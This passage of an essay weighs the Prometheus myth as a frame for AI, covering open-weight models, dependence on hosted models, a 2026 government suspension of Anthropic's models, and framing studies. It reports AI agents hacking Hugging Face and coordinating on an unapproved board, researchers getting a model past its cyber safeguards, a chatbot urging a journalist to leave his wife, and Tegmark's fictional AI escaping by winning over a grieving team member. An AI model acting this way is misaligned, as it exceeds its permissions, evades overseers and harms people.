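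Altman told *Vanity Fair* that OpenAI was willing to accept "some things going wrong" so that many people could hold and use AI. His example was open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run a copy. He expects these models to cause a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", but he would not ban them. He said society will have to accept "some fairly severe cyber incidents" in exchange for the liberty these models bring.

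In *Prometheus Bound*, Prometheus himself is punished for the gift. Macfarlane, in an essay for the American Psychoanalytic Association, takes the story to mean that innovation benefits everyone but brings punishment on the innovator. Altman's situation is the reverse, because he heads a company that sells AI and tops a list of powerful people, while the people harmed by the cyber incidents would mostly be strangers to him. Hesiod's version fits this better, because in it the humans who receive the fire also suffer for it, without being asked whether they want it.

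Altman could reply that keeping AI from people also has victims, and nobody asks them either. That is a reasonable defence of wide access, but it doesn't explain why he should be the one to decide how many incidents are worth it. LiFO's *Από τον Oppenheimer στον Προμηθέα* (2026) ("From Oppenheimer to Prometheus"), a Greek news report on the *Vanity Fair* list, asks who gave a few companies the right to decide how much risk everyone else can bear. Its photo caption observes that Altman, who warns about the concentration of power, is well placed to see the problem from his own position.

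Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, objects to this whole kind of conversation. She argues that it suits the heads of technology companies when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their businesses. Asking whether Altman is Prometheus is a clear example, because it makes his motives the main issue, though a government can limit cyber incidents without knowing what they are.

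### The company as Olympus

Antonio Martínez, who teaches computing in Buenos Aires, gives the AI companies the opposite role. In Perfil's *Lo que Prometeo no se imaginó* (2026) ("What Prometheus Didn't Imagine"), he begins with a moment he thinks readers usually overlook, when Zeus discovers the theft and goes after Prometheus rather than the fire. Humans already have the fire, and nothing can undo that. But Martínez argues that Zeus can still control who gave it, on what terms, and what humans owe in return. He treats this debt as separate from owning the fire.

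His Olympus consists of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. He says that only these four have enough training data, enough computing power and the researchers to combine them into a leading language model. Start-ups, universities and governments get their fire through an API, which lets their software send requests to a model on somebody else's computers. They pay by the token, a small piece of text, and accept terms that may change from one quarter to the next.

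Martínez is a security analyst for the city government of Buenos Aires, which sought a conversational AI system this year to replace the telephone operators at its citizens' helpline. He writes that the city got a layer of software on top of foreign models, and so paid "for the torch, not for the flame". He also thinks the companies move fast on purpose, because the first to arrive can make customers dependent on it. By the time a regulator steps in, he argues, undoing that dependence costs more than anyone wants to pay.

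Martínez's list of four companies leaves out Anthropic, and he doesn't discuss open-weight models, which a city with enough computers could run itself. But his point about dependence still applies to any hosted model, meaning one that runs on the computers of its developer or another provider, who can restrict it or switch it off.

The myth fits his argument less well than he suggests. If the companies are Olympus and released the flame themselves, as he says they did, nobody stole it. Zeus also lets humans keep the fire, whereas the provider of a hosted model can withdraw access. A closer parallel to that comes earlier in Hesiod, when Zeus is angry about the meat and stops giving humans fire.

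In Hesiod, the gift with a hidden harm that the gods send humans is Pandora. Martínez gets to her at the end, when he recalls that Zeus did not punish Prometheus alone, and he promises to tell that story in his next column. The people who sign up for AI without reading the terms would then be like Epimetheus, who forgot the warning and accepted what Zeus sent.

### The machine as Prometheus

A few writers, including the technology commentator John Nosta, cast AI itself as Prometheus. This changes AI's role from something one party takes from another to a character that acts and can have its own plans.

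The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a fictional story in which a secret group at a technology company, the Omega Team, builds an AI called Prometheus that is good at designing better versions of itself. The team keeps it cut off from the internet so that it cannot escape. Prometheus earns them money, first from small online tasks and then from films, and they use it to buy influence over news and politics until they control the world. Later in the book, Tegmark imagines ways Prometheus might break out, including one in which it wins over a grieving member of the team.

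Tegmark's Prometheus is an AI held captive by humans, who take the role Zeus has in the Greek play. A reader who knows the play will be inclined to side with the prisoner, which may be a mistake, because Tegmark's prisoner might not love humanity. In the opening story, the AI is dangerous even if it never escapes, because the Omega Team use what it gives them to take power.

| Speaker | Date | Who is Prometheus? | Who is Zeus or Olympus? | What follows |
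|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark (fiction) | 2017 | The AI | The team that confines it | Its makers take over the world, or it escapes |
| Sundar Pichai | 2018 | Nobody | Nobody | AI will matter more than fire, and has drawbacks too |
| Marc Andreessen | 2023 | A figure from our nightmares | The gods who torture him; he names no modern Zeus | People should stop being afraid and build AI |
| Virginia Postrel | After the October 2023 manifesto | Humanity's benefactor | A tyrant | People should be grateful for technology |
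| Sam Altman, prompted by his interviewer | October 2026 | OpenAI, more or less | A "small priesthood" of insiders | Everyone should have AI, at the price of some serious incidents |
| Antonio Martínez | October 2026 | Whoever hands over the fire; he names no one | Four AI companies | Everyone else rents the flame and owes a debt |

### The name on the door

Several AI projects are called Prometheus, though the name may not reflect a philosophy. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, gave it to a company he started with the scientist Vik Bajaj. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the company had $6.2 billion in funding and would build AI for engineering and manufacturing, including computers, cars and spacecraft.

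The columnist Yu Dawei finds an elaborate meaning in the name of Bezos's company, Prometheus, in Caixin's *AI时代盗火者，Prometheus引领第四次工业革命？* ("A fire thief for the AI age", June 2026). Yu writes that Bezos sees the physical laws behind heavy engineering, fluid dynamics and quantum materials as the heavenly fire of the digital age. In Yu's account, these laws were hidden in the creator's "black box", and people could discover them only through slow trial and error, expensive experiments and countless explosions. The company wants to build the laws directly into large AI models.

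In Yu's version, the fire is knowledge of nature, and AI is how people get hold of it, rather like the fennel stalk. Radio Free's *Bezos Stole the Fire, Nobody's Home to Notice* (2026), an opinion piece about the same company from the same month, makes AI the fire and Bezos the thief. It describes a shiver of excitement and dread on reading that Bezos intended to harness artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The company's name would suit both readings equally well, so neither follows from it.

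Meta, the owner of Facebook, is building a huge data centre in Ohio called Prometheus, but the name may refer to the great size of the Titans rather than to stolen fire. Meta's next data centre, in Louisiana, is called Hyperion, after another Titan, who was the father of the Sun and had no part in the theft of fire.

Microsoft used the name Prometheus in February 2023 for the system behind its new Bing chatbot, which combined a model from OpenAI with Bing's search index so that answers could draw on current web pages. Within days, the chatbot told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

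## Where does the comparison fit AI, and where does it mislead?

### Taking the gift back

In Hesiod, Zeus never gets the stolen fire back. Whether AI resembles fire in this respect depends on how a company releases it.

The comparison works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download. In November 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, posted about running the model Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop. Alibaba, the Chinese company that made Qwen, cannot delete his copy. He could also give a friend a copy and keep his own, as a person can light a neighbour's torch without losing the flame. The main limit is that the largest models need many expensive chips, as a fire needs fuel, so a government could still slow their spread by restricting the hardware.

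A hosted model is different because it never leaves its provider's computers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, especially against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which trusted partners used to defend software, had fewer. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued an export control order requiring the company to immediately cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

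The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a minor lapse, because weaker models could find the same flaws and every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often.

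The government lifted the ban in stages. On 26 June it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, in a letter clearing the model for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

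A government can have a hosted model shut off worldwide in an evening. The people who use one are like Frankenstein's creature, who could enjoy the beggars' fire but not light his own. But if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the order removed a product but left the ability that worried the government available elsewhere. Shutting off a model also doesn't affect the programs people have already written with it or the flaws they have already found.

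### Fire has no plans

Fire can burn down a city, but it does not look for a way around a firebreak, so the comparison misleads when AI systems choose their own actions. Many now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps and choose the steps themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, found that OpenAI's agents had spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had coordinated the attack on a message board that nobody had approved.

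The most important way in which the comparison with fire misleads is that AI agents can work towards a result and change tactics when something blocks them. People trying to stop an agent may therefore have to hide their plans from it, which firefighters never have to do with a fire. Andreessen argued that AI has no goals because, like a toaster, it isn't alive, but an agent doesn't have to be alive to work towards a result. Whether agents want anything in the way people do is an open question.

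Pandora is a closer match, at least as the historian Adrienne Mayor reads her. The World Economic Forum's *What Pandora's Box tells us about AI* describes this reading, in which she is an artificial being, "made, not born". Hephaestus builds her to Zeus's specifications. She has no parents, childhood memories or emotions, and her one mission is to get into a human home and unseal the jar. On the most famous vase painting of her, she stands stiffly with an uncanny smile.

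The article compares Epimetheus, who accepts the gift of Pandora, to people who expect to fix AI's problems as they come up, and suggests that Facebook founder Mark Zuckerberg is one of them. It compares Prometheus to those who urge caution, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking. Prometheus did warn his brother Epimetheus about the gift, but he is an odd model of caution because he also stole fire.

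The reading of Pandora as a programmed robot without emotions goes partly beyond Hesiod. The deceitful nature that Hermes gives her resembles programming, but Hesiod never says that she lacks emotions, and he makes her the ancestor of all women, which would not fit a robot.

Pandora also does exactly what Zeus intends, which is to cause harm. Researchers who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue their developers' goals, worry about harm that no developer wanted. By their standard, Pandora is aligned with Zeus. Her story is a better warning about people who build AI to hurt others, or about accepting a gift from someone who hates you.

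Victor Frankenstein's creature is a closer comparison for the alignment problem than stolen fire, because Victor hoped to create a grateful new species but his creature became a murderer. But the creature turns violent only after people mistreat him, while an AI system can pick up an unwanted goal from its training without any mistreatment.

### Who answers for the fire?

Whitney Milam wrote *Stealing Fire is the Easy Part*, an essay about who should be responsible for AI, in response to the June suspension. Milam sees two stories in the suspension. In one, the AI company is Victor Frankenstein, deciding alone what its creation can safely do. In the other, the company is Prometheus on the rock, protesting that the punishment is disproportionate. Milam thinks both are true, and casts the government as a clumsy Zeus who intervenes with an export order because he doesn't trust AI companies to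 restrain themselves.

Milam also asks who suffers the consequences. In June, both the giver and the receivers did, as in Hesiod. Anthropic could not sell its best models, and its customers lost a tool that most of them had presumably not misused. The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Her main point is that the public is asking AI companies "Why do you get to decide", and that no amount of documentation about a model's safety will answer that. She wants an institution outside the companies to decide who may use powerful AI and how, and she wants people to be able to inspect and appeal its decisions. She compares it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines.

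Milam's example of a technology that handles this well is fusion, which aims to generate power from the reaction that fuels the Sun. It is probably the most literal attempt anyone has made to steal fire from the heavens. She says fusion companies discuss their possible failures in public and cannot decide by themselves when a reactor is safe enough to use. She believes the public has let them proceed because it can watch outsiders judge their work.

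Milam has spent years building public trust for two fusion companies, and she openly says that she is praising a field she worked in. She also concedes that fusion has had an easier time than AI, with decades for debate before much is at stake and an existing regulator to take charge. This concession weakens her argument more than she admits, because by her own account the rules for fusion are arriving before there is a product to regulate. People may be calm about fusion because they can see the oversight, or because it has not yet affected them.

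Ordinary nuclear power is a useful test of Milam's explanation because it has both an outside regulator and a product. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has overseen American reactors since 1975, yet people have argued bitterly about them throughout. So independent oversight doesn't guarantee public trust, though it may be necessary for it.

Her description of AI companies also needs correcting, because they do not always do all the grading themselves. Anthropic says that before it launched Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped its own staff attack the safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. But the company still decided whether to release the model. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and said it would help develop a voluntary industry standard.

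So Milam is right about the most important part, who has the power to say no. The government said no in June, but its letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic complied but objected, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. On this point, Anthropic and Milam, its critic, both want a Zeus who has to follow rules. Plato's Zeus, who gives everyone a share of justice, is the closest example in the Greek texts, but he does it by decree.

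Milam ends by claiming that Promethean figures are celebrated or destroyed depending on whether they take responsibility for what they did. Taking responsibility is good advice for companies, but the claim doesn't describe earlier Promethean figures very well. Percy Shelley's hero triumphs without apologizing for the fire, and Oppenheimer lost his security clearance after trying to take responsibility for the bomb.

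### The people the story leaves out

Prometheus steals the fire by himself. Vinsel, who teaches technology studies at Virginia Tech, thinks this is why few experts in his field use the story. Most of them reject technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society regardless of what people choose. But people who invoke Prometheus today tend to go straight from an invention to a catastrophe. Vinsel's example is an essay by the Icelandic writer Andri Snær Magnason, which goes from inventors such as James Watt, known for the steam engine, to greenhouse gas emissions and leaves out the billions of human decisions in between.

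The events of June 2026 support Vinsel's objection, because a story with one thief and one angry god would leave out most of what happened. Anthropic chose how strict to make the safeguards and when to launch. Amazon's researchers looked for a way around them. Officials decided that a report of one bypass justified an export control, and they based it on nationality, which Anthropic could not check. If they had based it on something else, many customers might have kept their access.

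Determinism can also be convenient for the people who build AI, because it implies that no one is to blame for bringing a technology that was coming anyway. Milam complains that the most candid heads of AI companies say both that AI may endanger civilisation and that nobody can stop it.

Vinsel concedes that the feeling behind the myth is reasonable, because the combined effects of a technology escape any one person's control. Someone who cycles to work still has to live with climate change, and someone who keeps a flip phone is still surrounded by people staring at smartphones. But wars, pandemics and economic shifts are also beyond any one person's control, he says, and the myth encourages people to blame technology for changes that have other causes. For example, he cites research by the economist Susan Houseman and others showing that manufacturing efficiency has grown very slowly in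 recent decades, as evidence against the common assumption that automation destroyed American manufacturing jobs. He concludes that we should drop the myth in most cases.

His complaint that the story singles out technology is the weaker of the two, because a story about technology can be useful without explaining wars. His complaint that it leaves out decisions is stronger, but it applies to some parts of AI more than others. The spread of AI through offices and schools takes millions of choices, which a story about a single thief leaves out. The story is a fair picture of the decision to publish a model's weights, because one company can make it and nobody can reverse it afterwards.

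### Does the comparison change anyone's mind?

Andreessen thinks the myth makes people afraid of technology, and Vinsel thinks it leads them to the wrong solutions. Both assume the myth affects what people believe. Researchers have run several experiments on how different descriptions of AI affect people, but none tested Prometheus or stolen fire.

The study closest to the Prometheus comparison is *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some then read a "social progress" sentence saying AI could improve lives, some read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both, and some read neither. They then rated their support for AI, scored from 0 to 4. Average support was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the frightening one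 and 2.50 after neither. The difference between the hopeful and frightening sentences was statistically significant but small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and neither sentence had a clear effect compared with reading nothing extra.

Some participants also saw pictures, which made no clear difference on their own. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the frightening sentence beside menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence beside images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri. Participants never saw the phrase "Pandora's box", which was only the researchers' label. The experiment tested a one-sentence warning before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed, so it provides little evidence of what effect a myth can have.

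Reading a longer text about AI can change people's opinions, though human-like wording may not be the cause. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States. Most of them read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles used human-like language, such as saying that models "think", and the other half avoided it. Before and after the reading, the researchers asked about blame for harms, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. When they combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence of little or no difference between the two styles on every measure except one, which was inconclusive.

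A separate group of 97 people read articles about AI catastrophes, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was very strong, since the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. But the articles also made arguments, so nobody can tell how much the comparison contributed. The study also measured opinions immediately after a single session, and a story that people hear all their lives may affect them differently.

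Presenting AI as a character seems to affect what people think it is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 470 people watched either a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. They then rated how far the models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, and a second study of 604 people found the same. In the second study, the machine video also made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. Calling AI Prometheus might therefore lead people to credit it with more of a mind than calling it fire would, but no one has tested this.

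Vinsel's complaint about missing people has some indirect support. Between July 2022 and March 2023, the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that studies public communication, tested messages about AI on 7,867 adults. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI Methods Supplement* (2026) reports that people who read about the humans who design, test and use AI agreed less with the idea that AI doesn't need humans. Their scores were about 4% or 6% lower than those of people who read nothing, depending on the version. The institute also tested metaphors, though plainer ones than Prometheus. Agreement that biased AI causes harm rose by less than 2% when people read that AI "echoes" society's biases, but by 6.5% when the message added that it echoes the interests of the powerful.

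FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that participants who had feared an AI takeover seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious. The institute wants to help advocates talk about bias, and it welcomes this reassurance. But that is a poor reason to stop worrying about a takeover, because an agent can pursue a harmful goal whether or not it is conscious.
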